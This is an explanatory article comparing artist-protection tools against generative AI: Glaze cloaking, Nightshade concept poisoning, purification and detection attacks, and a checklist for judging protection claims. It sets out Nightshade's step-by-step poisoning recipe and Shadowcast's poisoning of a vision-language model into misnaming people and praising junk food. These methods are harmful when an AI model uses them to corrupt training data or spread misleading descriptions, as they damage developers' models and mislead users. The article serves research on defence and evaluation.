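The features don't have to move all the way to the target. A face recogniser identifies the person correctly until the features cross into someone else's region, but a generator's output changes gradually as the features move. Even a partial shift produces a blend of two styles, which may be useless to a mimic who wants a convincing copy.

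### How artists rated the protection

Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 artists, and 151 of them also took a longer second survey. The researchers imitated mimics by fine-tuning models on the work of four living artists, who supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pieces each, and of 195 historical artists. Participants then judged the results for all four living artists and nine of the historical ones. For each attempt, they saw four originals and four imitations and rated how well the protection had worked on a five-point scale. The figures below are the share of ratings in the top two categories, "successful" and "very successful":

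| Model the mimic used | Artists copied | No cloak | Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | living | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | living | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |
| scenario.gg, a commercial service | living | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| scenario.gg, a commercial service | historical | 7.2% | 92.1% |

The low ratings for unprotected art show that participants weren't approving everything. With DALL·E-mega, however, about 30% of ratings counted protection as successful for art that had none, most likely because this older model draws badly. A high rating therefore shows that the imitation failed, but the reason may be that the picture is poor rather than that it is in the target style.

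An automatic test used a classifier to guess the genre of imitations of all 199 artists. With Stable Diffusion, the artist's own genre was missing from the classifier's top three guesses for about 2% of imitations without Glaze and 96% with it. Genre is a coarse measure of style, but the result makes it less likely that the 13 artists in the survey were unusual.

The participants came through artists' professional networks, and 97% expected image generators to reduce some artists' job security. They know style well, but an artist's income depends on the judgement of clients, and a client who wants something roughly similar might accept an imitation that an artist would reject.

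Over 92% of the artists were willing to post work altered at the standard budget of p = 0.05 instead of the original. About a third would also accept p = 0.2, at which the changes are plainly visible, although it raised the protection rating by less than 3 points. Many already post low-resolution or watermarked copies. The University of Chicago team reports that the changes are easiest to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

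Glaze also worked when the artist and the mimic used different feature extractors, with ratings above 90%. In the original tests, ratings stayed above 85% after the mimic added noise, compressed the images or retrained the extractor on cloaked art. Later attacks were more effective, and the team has updated Glaze in response.

### When only part of a portfolio is cloaked

When artists had cloaked only a quarter of the work that the mimic trained on, raters still judged the protection successful in 87.2% of ratings. Fawkes did much worse when cloaked photographs were mixed with uncloaked ones. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that a partial shift is enough to make a generator produce a visibly wrong style.

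The 87.2% applies to a mimic who uses the whole mixture. If a quarter of 24 artworks are cloaked, the other 18 are clean, which is nearly the 20 that a mimic needs. A mimic who can tell which are clean can leave out the rest. Shan and colleagues tested an outlier detector trained on 20 clean works by the same artist, and it found fewer than 53% of the cloaked pieces. But a mimic can more easily use copies saved before Glaze's release in March 2023, which are all clean. Shan and colleagues concede that a mimic can copy established artists from older work alone.

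Newer artists are in a better position. Over 40% of the surveyed artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year. If they cloaked their new work, more than a fifth of their online work would be protected after one year. More than 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of those worried less about theft of their old style.

Glaze has little or no effect when a model has already learned the style in its original training, as the University of Chicago warns for Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime. The table shows good results for historical artists because the mimic in those tests fine-tuned the model on cloaked paintings, which trained it on a wrong version of a familiar style. A real mimic can skip the fine-tuning and prompt the original model for a Van Gogh-style image.

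### How Nightshade poisons a word

Nightshade attacks the general model that everyone uses. It needs a concept to damage, such as "dog", and an unrelated destination concept, such as "cat". It makes the poisons as follows:

1. Select captions. From a large set of captioned dog pictures, it finds the 5,000 captions whose meaning is closest to "dog" according to a generator's text encoder. It then draws as many as it needs at random, so that a defender can't repeat the selection.
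2. Generate anchor images. It asks an undamaged generator for "a photo of a cat" until there is one anchor for every poison.
3. Collide each dog picture with a different anchor, using the same kind of objective as Glaze and a slightly larger budget of 0.07.

Nightshade takes about a minute and a half to make each poisoned image on a graphics card. A model trained on these images learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Unlike Glaze, Nightshade is meant to change content, so it moves a picture toward one with different content.

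The anchors are generated images because real photographs of cats vary in pose, background and lighting, so their effects on the model partly cancel. Generated cats are closer to how the model represents a typical cat. Caption selection also reduces variation by excluding captions that mention dogs only in passing.

Shan and colleagues compared Nightshade with giving cat pictures false dog captions. False captions took 500 to 1,000 images per concept, Glaze's method, adapted to this purpose, took about 800, and Nightshade took about 100. Since a perturbed dog can at best match the features of a real cat, most of the improvement over false captions must come from the more consistent captions and anchors rather than from the collision. The collision mainly hides the mismatch between image and caption. A standard filter that compares images with captions caught 89% of the falsely captioned pictures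 but only 47% of Nightshade's, because it uses a different extractor, for which the perturbed dog is still mostly a dog. Removing the Nightshade images it caught lowered the attack's success by less than 4 points.

In the main tests, the researchers attacked 91 objects and 30 art styles on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned images and updated the other three (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) with 100,000 new ones. An attack counts as successful when the poisoned model's picture no longer shows the requested concept. With 50 poisons, 70 to 80% of pictures were wrong, and with 200, over 84% were, compared with less than 8% for unpoisoned models. Quality dropped with as few as 25 poisons, when participants in a user study considered only 40% of the pictures showing the right concept usable.

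### Why a rare concept needs few poisons

A model learns what "dog" looks like almost entirely from pictures whose captions mention dogs or something related, so the number of other pictures in the training set hardly affects how many poisoned images an attack needs. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, 92% of nouns each appear in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images. Shan and colleagues found that an attack needs poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept.

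For the model trained from scratch, this means very few poisons, since its training data held an average of only 2,260 related images per concept. Two per cent of that is 45. But 0.04% of 600 million is still 240,000 images, and the number of related images is often higher. If the 2% rule also holds at that scale, which is well beyond the tests, the numbers for a model trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic would be:

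| Concept | Share of images related to it | Clean related images | Poisons at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 |
| dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |

The figure of 100 poisons for the large models reflects the small size of the update that contained them. Those models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 images, but the update had only 100,000 images in total. If it had the same mix of subjects as the original data, it contained only about 160 clean images related to each concept, so 100 poisons were a large share. The tests therefore show that a small update can overwrite what a model learned from far more data, which matters because developers often update existing models. They are not evidence that 100 images would damage one concept in a model trained from scratch on hundreds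 of millions.

The damage can also persist through further training on clean images. After 500 poisons had damaged a concept in Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers trained the model on another 200,000 clean images, and 84% of its pictures of that concept were still wrong.

### Related words, other models and wider damage

A developer can't avoid the damage by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' prompts, because the model represents related words in similar ways. Shan and colleagues poisoned one concept at a time in Stable Diffusion XL and tested 2,000 concepts, grouped by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's feature space:

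| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | Wrong pictures with 100 poisons | Wrong pictures with 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The error rate in the last row is no higher than that of an undamaged model, so most of the vocabulary is unaffected. Association between concepts can matter as well as distance. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, but not those in the style of Van Gogh.

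The poisons transferred well between generators. When the attacker and the developer used different models, 200 poisons made 72 to 90% of the pictures wrong. Poisons made with Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, making at least 85% of the pictures wrong on every other model. These rates are far higher than those for collision attacks on unknown classifiers in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. One likely reason is that every generator's encoder must preserve much the same information to rebuild an image, while classifiers can separate their classes in many ways. The success measures also differ, so the comparison is rough.

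Poisoning many concepts at once can ruin a model's output even for words that nobody targeted. With 100 poisons for each of 250 concepts, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse on image quality and prompt matching than a generator from 2017. With 500 concepts, it scored close to random noise. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, calls this "model implosion" in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. But the 25,000 poisons for 250 concepts made up a fifth of all the images in that update, and with 500 concepts the share rose to a third. The model trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts, about 5% of its data, for similar damage. In a set of 600 million images, 5% would be 30 million.

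### What each tool is for

| | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Whose training it disrupts | a mimic who fine-tunes on one artist's work | a developer who trains or updates a general model |
| Images in that training | about 20, ideally most of them cloaked | thousands to billions, nearly all clean |
| What the features move toward | the same artwork in another style | a typical picture of another concept |
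| Intended result | imitations in the wrong style | wrong pictures for a common word |
| Who benefits | the artist who uses it | everyone whose images developers take without permission |

Glaze can succeed for one artist even if nobody else uses it. Nightshade needs enough poisoned images to change what a model learns for a word, and a single painter rarely publishes that many pictures of dogs. It is most practical for an owner who supplies a large share of the images for a rare term. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could poison its images of "Cinderella" and coordinate with other owners on a shared term such as "mermaid". Owners who share a term would do best to agree on which concept to move their images toward, so that their poisons don't partly cancel.

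Nightshade's makers present the damage as a deterrent. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), they say they aim "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that paying for licences becomes a reasonable alternative. A developer who takes images without permission has to screen millions or billions of them or risk having to return to an older version of the model. Shan and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would benefit the artwork's owner, because a developer who discards the poisoned images no longer trains on them.

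The argument fails if developers can easily clean the images and then use them. The deterrent also depends on developers believing that they will encounter enough poisoned images to matter, and the calculations above suggest that poisoning common words in a very large dataset takes many thousands of images.

Artists who want both effects can apply both tools to the same image. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who tested them before release, told Scientific American that she runs each work through Nightshade and then Glaze, as Zhao recommends. She can see the changes to her images and calls them a "necessary sacrifice". Processing one image can take her hours, though it took minutes in the researchers' tests.

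### Collisions in models that describe pictures

A vision-language model takes a picture and produces text, the reverse of what a text-to-image generator does. In *Shadowcast*, the source of the earlier example of low-fuel and check-engine lights, Xu and colleagues adapted feature collision to such models. In another task, to make a model call Donald Trump "Joe Biden", they perturbed pictures of Biden until their features resembled those of Trump pictures, and gave them captions that correctly named Biden.

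This reverses the roles in Nightshade. Nightshade perturbs dog pictures to spoil the word "dog", because a text-to-image generator starts from the word. Shadowcast uses Trump pictures as the target to spoil a model's answers about Trump, because a vision-language model starts from the image's features. Both attacks teach the model a false link between a word and a set of features, and the resulting errors depend on whether the model turns words into images or images into words. If a vision-language model used the same encoder, Nightshade's altered dog pictures would tend to make it describe cats as dogs.

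The captions need as much care as the images. Xu and colleagues had one model describe each picture and another rewrite the description to state the intended idea clearly. With 30 poisoned examples in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning set, the attack succeeded over 60% of the time on both naming tasks. With 50, the model called Trump "Biden" in over 95% of new pictures and confused the warning lights in over 80%. Its scores on two standard tests hardly changed, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the attack.

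Poisoning can also make a model that generates text give misleading descriptions, which a classifier cannot produce. Xu and colleagues paired pictures of healthy meals with captions praising their nutrients, then moved the pictures' latent features toward those of junk food. A model fine-tuned on these pairs described junk food as nutritious, in text that human raters found coherent. A similar test with pictures of children playing video games is less convincing, because the unpoisoned model already described the activity as good for physical health in about half of the pictures.

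The attack still worked on three of the four tasks after JPEG compression. It was generally weaker when the attacker computed the poisons on a surrogate vision-language model instead of the target. With one of the two surrogates, adding more poisons didn't reliably help on the junk-food task. For image protection, these results suggest that a collision can affect models other than generators, but only if it is computed on a suitable encoder. Xu and colleagues did not test Glaze or Nightshade images.

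### Releases, downloads and scraping up to 2026

Glaze has been free since March 2023, but the team keeps the code private to make attacks harder. In August 2023, the team added WebGlaze, an invitation-only website for artists without a powerful computer. The current version, 2.2, adds support for newer graphics cards on Windows, according to the University of Chicago's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*.

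Shan and colleagues counted 740,000 downloads of Glaze by June 2023, and 250,000 of Nightshade in the five days after its release. Zhao later reported five million downloads of Glaze after 21 months, and the University of Chicago Magazine has since put the figure at almost seven million. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge put the total for both tools at almost nine million. These numbers show strong interest but are a poor measure of how much protected art is online, because one artist may download several versions and another may protect hundreds of works with a single copy.

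After the first of the three scrapes of the artists' platform Cara in August 2026, the person responsible apologised and took the images down. A second scraper, who had no experience and relied on generative AI to do the work, posted images on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Nanda reports that the images were still there in late August despite many requests to remove them. Zhang Jingna, the photographer who founded Cara, has raised US$70,000 for legal action. She and the first scraper are building Lantern, a tool to help artists find out whether anyone has taken their work.

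Another platform, ArtStation, where many game artists keep their portfolios, got new owners in August 2026, who are making protection against AI training the default. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, reports that artists' reactions ranged from "finally" to "fine, but it's too late", since scrapers have probably been copying the site for three years. The protection consists of settings and tags, which scrapers can ignore, and the older copies contain enough clean artworks for a mimic to fine-tune a model.

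## Testing whether a protected artwork stays protected

Glaze's developers chose the fine-tuning software and countermeasures for the simulated mimics in their tests. A real mimic can choose both freely after the artist has published. A fair test should therefore use the same fine-tuning method for protected and unprotected art, chosen without the tool in mind. It should let the mimic try purification, which means processing the images to remove the perturbation before training on them. It should also include models that the tool didn't use to compute the perturbation. People should compare the resulting pictures, because automatic measures of style are often unreliable.

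### One test for three tools

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the same artists. Glaze and Mist move an image's latent representation toward a target, while Anti-DreamBooth raises the error of the network that removes noise. To simulate a mimic, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a popular public script on 18 images from each of five historical and five contemporary artists. They used the protected images either as they were or after purifying them in one of four ways. The most effective was noisy upscaling, which covers fine detail with random noise and then uses an image model to redraw it.

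For each artist, the researchers generated pictures from ten prompts. Five paid online raters compared each picture with one from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of judgements that preferred the picture made from protected art, averaged over separate questions about style and quality. A rate of 50% means protection makes no difference, and a rate near 0% means it works very well.

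With noisy upscaling, the median success rate was above 40% for all three tools. Even without purification, the mimic's success rate against Glaze was 30%. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze survey implies a rate of at most 10%, since imitations of unprotected art failed in about 4% of ratings and imitations of protected art succeeded in about 6%. They attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software and its settings, which artists can't control.

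Careless raters bias this measurement because they choose at random, which pushes every result toward 50%. But if the true rate for unpurified Glaze were 10%, half of all answers would have to be random to produce 30%. The researchers screened their raters, so carelessness probably explains only a small part of the gap.

A "best-of-4" result, in which the mimic keeps the best of the four purified attempts, is harder to interpret. It beat imitation from unprotected art for every tool, but the mimic had only one attempt from unprotected art. If all five attempts were equally good on average, the best would be one of the four purified ones 80% of the time.

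The raters were not artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice faults that these raters missed, but many of an artist's customers are not artists either.

### The Glaze team's reply

The dispute over purification began a year earlier with IMPRESS, a method that adjusts a protected image until a generator's encoder and decoder reproduce it consistently. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran its published code and found several limitations, including little effect for artists whose styles the model had not already learned well. Later evidence also suggests that IMPRESS is weak, but other purification methods can work better. Noisy upscaling succeeded in 43.5% of comparisons for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

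In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the University of Chicago team confirmed that noisy upscaling greatly weakened version 1 of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the method discards part of the original artwork, which is a particular problem for faces, textured art and high-contrast work. Art with flat colours and smooth surfaces is more vulnerable to the method. The team later added that Hönig and colleagues' own code produced better images than the team's first reimplementation of it.

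The objection is plausible for some styles, but it doesn't change the average result, because raters compared the final imitations with imitations of untouched art. Any style lost in purification therefore already counted against the mimic.

Glaze 2.1 followed with changes aimed at this attack, and Hönig and colleagues say it protects against the specific methods in their paper. The team illustrated the improvement with results for three types of image, which is weaker evidence than a rated comparison.

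The two groups disagree more deeply about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because updating Glaze doesn't protect the copies a mimic already has, while updating a scanner protects the same computer. Hönig and colleagues worry that artists who trust a weak tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Whether the benefit of partial protection outweighs this risk depends on how artists behave, which the experiments didn't measure.

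### Detecting and removing the perturbation

A developer who can recognise protected images can discard them or try to clean them. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to recognise and clean them. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed first checks for a known kind of perturbation, then uses what it has learned from public examples to estimate the perturbation and remove it. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. A single model also recognised images protected by several tools.

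A perfect score on clean images is stronger evidence when the test is larger. If a test of 3,000 images produces no false alarms, for example, the true rate could still be 0.1%. In a collection of 600 million, that would be 600,000 images, which a developer could easily do without.

Removal threatens Nightshade more than detection does, because its value as a deterrent depends on developers having to give up the protected images.

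The University of Chicago team keeps Glaze's code private, which probably hinders attacks that need the exact algorithm. But LightShed is trained on protected images, which anyone with a working copy of the program can produce, and Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze using the ordinary Windows application.

In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) investigated why detection works so well and found that the perturbations have regular patterns a detector can learn. They protected nine pictures with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze, then examined how LightShed's network represented all 36 versions, including the clean originals. Versions of the same picture clustered together, but within each cluster the protected ones differed from the clean one in a consistent way. The perturbations also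 strengthened frequencies that were already prominent in the picture, whereas random noise spreads across all frequencies.

The developers advise artists to use Nightshade and then Glaze, but applying both tools made the regular pattern stronger, which helps LightShed detect the images. But LightShed already detects almost all images treated with Nightshade alone.

The study's evidence is uneven. It uses only nine pictures, and LightShed was trained to detect these tools, so its response to them is unsurprising. One test is meant to show that the perturbation follows the picture's content. It compares the protected image with a partly blacked-out copy of the clean one, but the perturbation is so small that the difference depends mostly on how bright the blacked-out part was. The frequency analysis is more convincing because it doesn't use LightShed.

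### Changing the model

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied protections against image editing, in which someone gives a generator a picture and a text instruction. They computed six kinds of perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, capped at 16/255, and ran 2,100 editing tasks. They measured, in decibels (dB), how closely each edit matched the same edit of the clean picture. A gain of 3 dB halves the average squared difference.

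The protections hardly weakened when the editor was Stable Diffusion 2.0 instead of 1.5, probably because the two are closely related. The match between the edits of the protected and clean pictures was 13.8 to 16.0 dB on 1.5 and 13.9 to 15.7 dB on 2.0. But five newer editors with very different designs, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited protected pictures about as well as clean ones, although the evidence is a set of example pictures without measurements.

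Zhao and colleagues also built a purifier, EditorClean, on a generator with a different architecture. They trained it on ordinary public images with added noise, not on protected pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it improved the match by 2.8 to 5.5 dB, to between 17.5 and 19.4 dB. Clean pictures put through the same purifier reached 19.6 dB, so some protections had almost no effect left.

Perturbations can also disrupt the newer architecture. Three of the protections badly disrupted edits by Step1X-Edit, one of the five newer editors, when they were recomputed on that model. EditorClean removed much of that effect too, because it uses a different model. A protection can therefore work on an old or a new generator, but the mimic can choose a purifier that wasn't used to compute the protection.

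### How added noise hides a small shift

In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest why these perturbations can fail to affect generators. An image encoder in this family of models produces a mean and a variance for every latent value, and tools such as Glaze act on the means. Across five encoders, a change to the picture moved the means, on average, by at most 0.78 times the size of the change, and the variances by up to 6.5 times. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the encoder weakens protective shifts.

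This conclusion needs more support, because the encoder may shrink the differences between ordinary pictures just as much. The relevant measure is the size of the shift relative to the distance between, say, the artist's style and the target style.

The second part of the explanation concerns the noise that a generator adds before it edits or learns from an image. If z₀ is the clean latent representation and δ_z the shift, the noisy version at step t is:

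z_t = √ᾱ_t (z₀ + δ_z) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

Here ε is random noise, and √ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as t increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the shift is about 0.2 times its original size at step 700 of 1,000.

The formula multiplies the picture and the shift by the same factor, so the shift disappears first because it was smaller to begin with. Suppose the picture's latent values have a typical size of 1 and the shift a size of 0.1. At step 700 these become 0.2 and 0.02, under noise of about 0.98. Averaging over 100 neighbouring values reduces the noise to about 0.1, so a broad shape in the picture stands out but the shift doesn't. The generator fills in the rest from what it has learned about ordinary images.

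Measurements fit this account. Qiu and colleagues measured how much a protection changed the generator's output using FID, a statistical distance between two sets of pictures. For ACE, the texture-based method described earlier, FID fell from 168 at step 100 to 21 at step 700.

Editing often starts from a very noisy version of the image, whereas fine-tuning also uses steps with less noise, so collisions should hold up better against fine-tuning. The results matched this prediction. Glaze scored 139 in the fine-tuning tests and 49 in the editing tests, Nightshade scored 141 and 50, and random noise scored 22 and 6. All methods had the same pixel cap of 8/255, but the released tools use a perceptual budget, so the figures describe the methods better than the tools.

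### Whether a target makes protection last longer

Two studies allow a comparison between targeted and untargeted protections after purification. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a mimic taught a generator the styles of three artists from images with perturbations of up to 8/255. An automatic classifier then tried to recognise the genre of the imitations, and it succeeded for 99.7% of those made from unprotected art. Mist and PhotoGuard move the image toward a target, while AdvDM and SDS have none. Higher figures in the table mean less protection:

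| Processing before training | Mist | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | SDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 12% | 9% | 17% |
| JPEG compression | 90% | 92% | 66% | 65% |
| GridPure, an earlier purifier | 91% | 88% | 94% | 77% |
| EditorClean | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The untargeted methods lasted longer under JPEG compression. With GridPure, the order was mixed, and after EditorClean almost nothing remained of any of them.

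By contrast, in the editing tests at 16/255, the two targeted methods still had the most effect after EditorClean. Edits of the pictures they protected were about 2 dB worse than edits of purified clean pictures, compared with 1 dB for AdvDM and less than 0.5 dB for SDS. Most of this difference disappeared at 8/255.

The second study, *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), found a small advantage for AdvDM over Mist. Across two face datasets and two fine-tuning methods, pictures generated from purified AdvDM images always resembled the real person slightly less than those generated from purified Mist images. Together, these results don't show that a target makes protection more durable. The benefit of a common direction, discussed earlier, applies before purification and may not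 remain afterward.

### Why an average hides vulnerable artworks

Hönig and colleagues found large differences among their ten artists. Kang, Park and colleagues measured this variation for 300 artworks in a larger study, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026). They applied six protection methods at nine strengths, from 2/255 to 18/255, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artwork at a time.

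Fine-tuning is partly random, so repeated runs on the same image give different results. But results varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated runs. An artwork that was hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others.

This pattern makes protection predictable. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to estimate protection from properties of the artwork and from how existing generators respond to the protected image. On one of three scores, its typical error was 0.166 on a scale where 0 means no protection and 1 means the imitation is no better than the unmodified generator's. Using the result of an actual fine-tuning run to predict other runs gave an error of 0.153 but took about eight times as much compute. Using the average for the method and strength, which papers usually report, gave an error of 0.213.

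The tool PATINA uses such predictions to choose a method and strength for each artwork. At the same average visibility, it left 3.8% of artworks below the study's basic threshold, compared with 17.8% when every artwork got the same treatment. Among the hardest quarter of artworks, the figures were 3% and 48%.

Strong purification removed much of this gain. Even with the best single method at 18/255, only 47 to 55% of artworks passed after noisy upscaling, depending on the score. PATINA could at least warn artists in advance. On the same score as before, 33% of the artworks it flagged passed, compared with 74% of the others.

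Passing the test also shows only modest protection, because a mimic can keep generating pictures until one is usable. Five raters set the basic threshold at the point where about half of the generated pictures had lost the style or were too distorted to use. If each picture fails independently half of the time, four attempts produce at least one usable picture 94% of the time. At the study's stricter threshold, where 80% fail, ten attempts do so 89% of the time.

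### Failures that all small perturbations share

Most of these failures are not specific to feature collision. Anti-DreamBooth, AdvDM and SDS have no target, yet purification weakened them too. Any perturbation small enough for viewers to accept is also small enough for a good image model to treat as a flaw and redraw. With all of these methods, the mimic has the advantage of acting second, as with face cloaks, and can also use older, clean copies.

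A collision may also match the target in only one encoder's features. A filter can look for disagreement between that encoder and another, as the caption filter tested on Nightshade did. An untargeted push leaves less for such a filter to find because it doesn't give the image a consistent second meaning.

Protection also usually moves an image's latent features only part of the way to the target. Qiu and colleagues found that the latent representations of protected images stayed close to the originals, with an average similarity of about 0.65, and hardly resembled the intended targets. A partial shift can be enough to disrupt how a model learns a style during fine-tuning, but much of the original remains for the generator to recover.

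### Effort, careless mimics and newer defences

Removing these protections took little effort in tests. EditorClean took about four hours to train on one consumer graphics card and then about a minute per image, roughly as long as Glaze needs to protect one. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* reaches a similar conclusion for general-purpose image models, which need no special training, and warns that these models will keep improving.

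 That 2026 paper adds that its researchers informed the makers of the affected tools.

Some mimics won't try to get around a protection, and Glaze does hinder them. In the test by Hönig and colleagues, a mimic who did nothing to counter Glaze got the worse picture in 70% of comparisons. But a mimic can also defeat a protection by accident. A different fine-tuning script weakened Glaze, perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 didn't work on newer editors, and JPEG compression alone restored most of the imitation in the table above. Websites often compress uploads, so some protection may be gone before a mimic downloads the image.

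Newer methods resist purification better, within limits. Yang and colleagues introduced AntiPure, which disrupts the purifier instead of the later fine-tuning. On one face dataset, the similarity between generated faces and the real person after purification was 0.61 with AntiPure and 0.64 with Anti-DreamBooth, the best earlier method. It was 0.69 for unprotected photographs, but these had not been purified, and purification itself may account for part of the drop.

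AntiPure worked better the longer the mimic purified, so a mimic could weaken it by purifying less. After ten rounds of purification, Anti-DreamBooth still outperformed it. AntiPure also needs access to the purifier's model, and the main tests covered only faces. Yang and colleagues don't expect AntiPure to hide a person's identity. The visible flaws it causes mainly help viewers recognise a fake.

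VOID makes the encoder's output more random and weakens the influence of the prompt. Its average FID was 365, compared with 113 for the best of 24 earlier defences. It still worked on two newer FLUX generators, but less strongly (FID 105 and 87). On one of these, ACE did no better than random noise.

VOID's advantage under countermeasures needs an independent check. When the simulated mimic added noise to the images, the reported scores of the two competing methods fell by exactly 10.00 in all six tests, a pattern that separate measurements would be unlikely to produce. The main results also rely on automatic measures, without human raters. Neither AntiPure nor VOID is a feature-collision method, so their results are not evidence that Glaze or Nightshade resists purification.

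### A checklist for protection claims

- The exact version and strength of the tool. Results for Glaze 1.1 don't settle how well 2.2 works, and a test at 16/255 says little about a perturbation that an artist would accept.
- Who chose the fine-tuning method, and whether it imitates unprotected art well. If it doesn't, a bad imitation of protected art proves nothing.
- Whether the mimic knew about the protection and could try several kinds of purification, including ones newer than the tool.
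- Whether unprotected images went through the same purification for comparison.
- Whether the test included a generator with a different architecture, beyond another version of the same one.
- Who rated the pictures, what they compared them with, and how the researchers dealt with careless answers.
- How many artworks and artists the test covered, how much repeated runs varied, and how the hardest quarter did.
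- What share of the mimic's pictures failed, and how many attempts a mimic would need for one good picture.
- Whether a detector can recognise the protection, and whether a developer can then clean the image and keep it.
- How much of the artist's work is already online without protection or with an older version.
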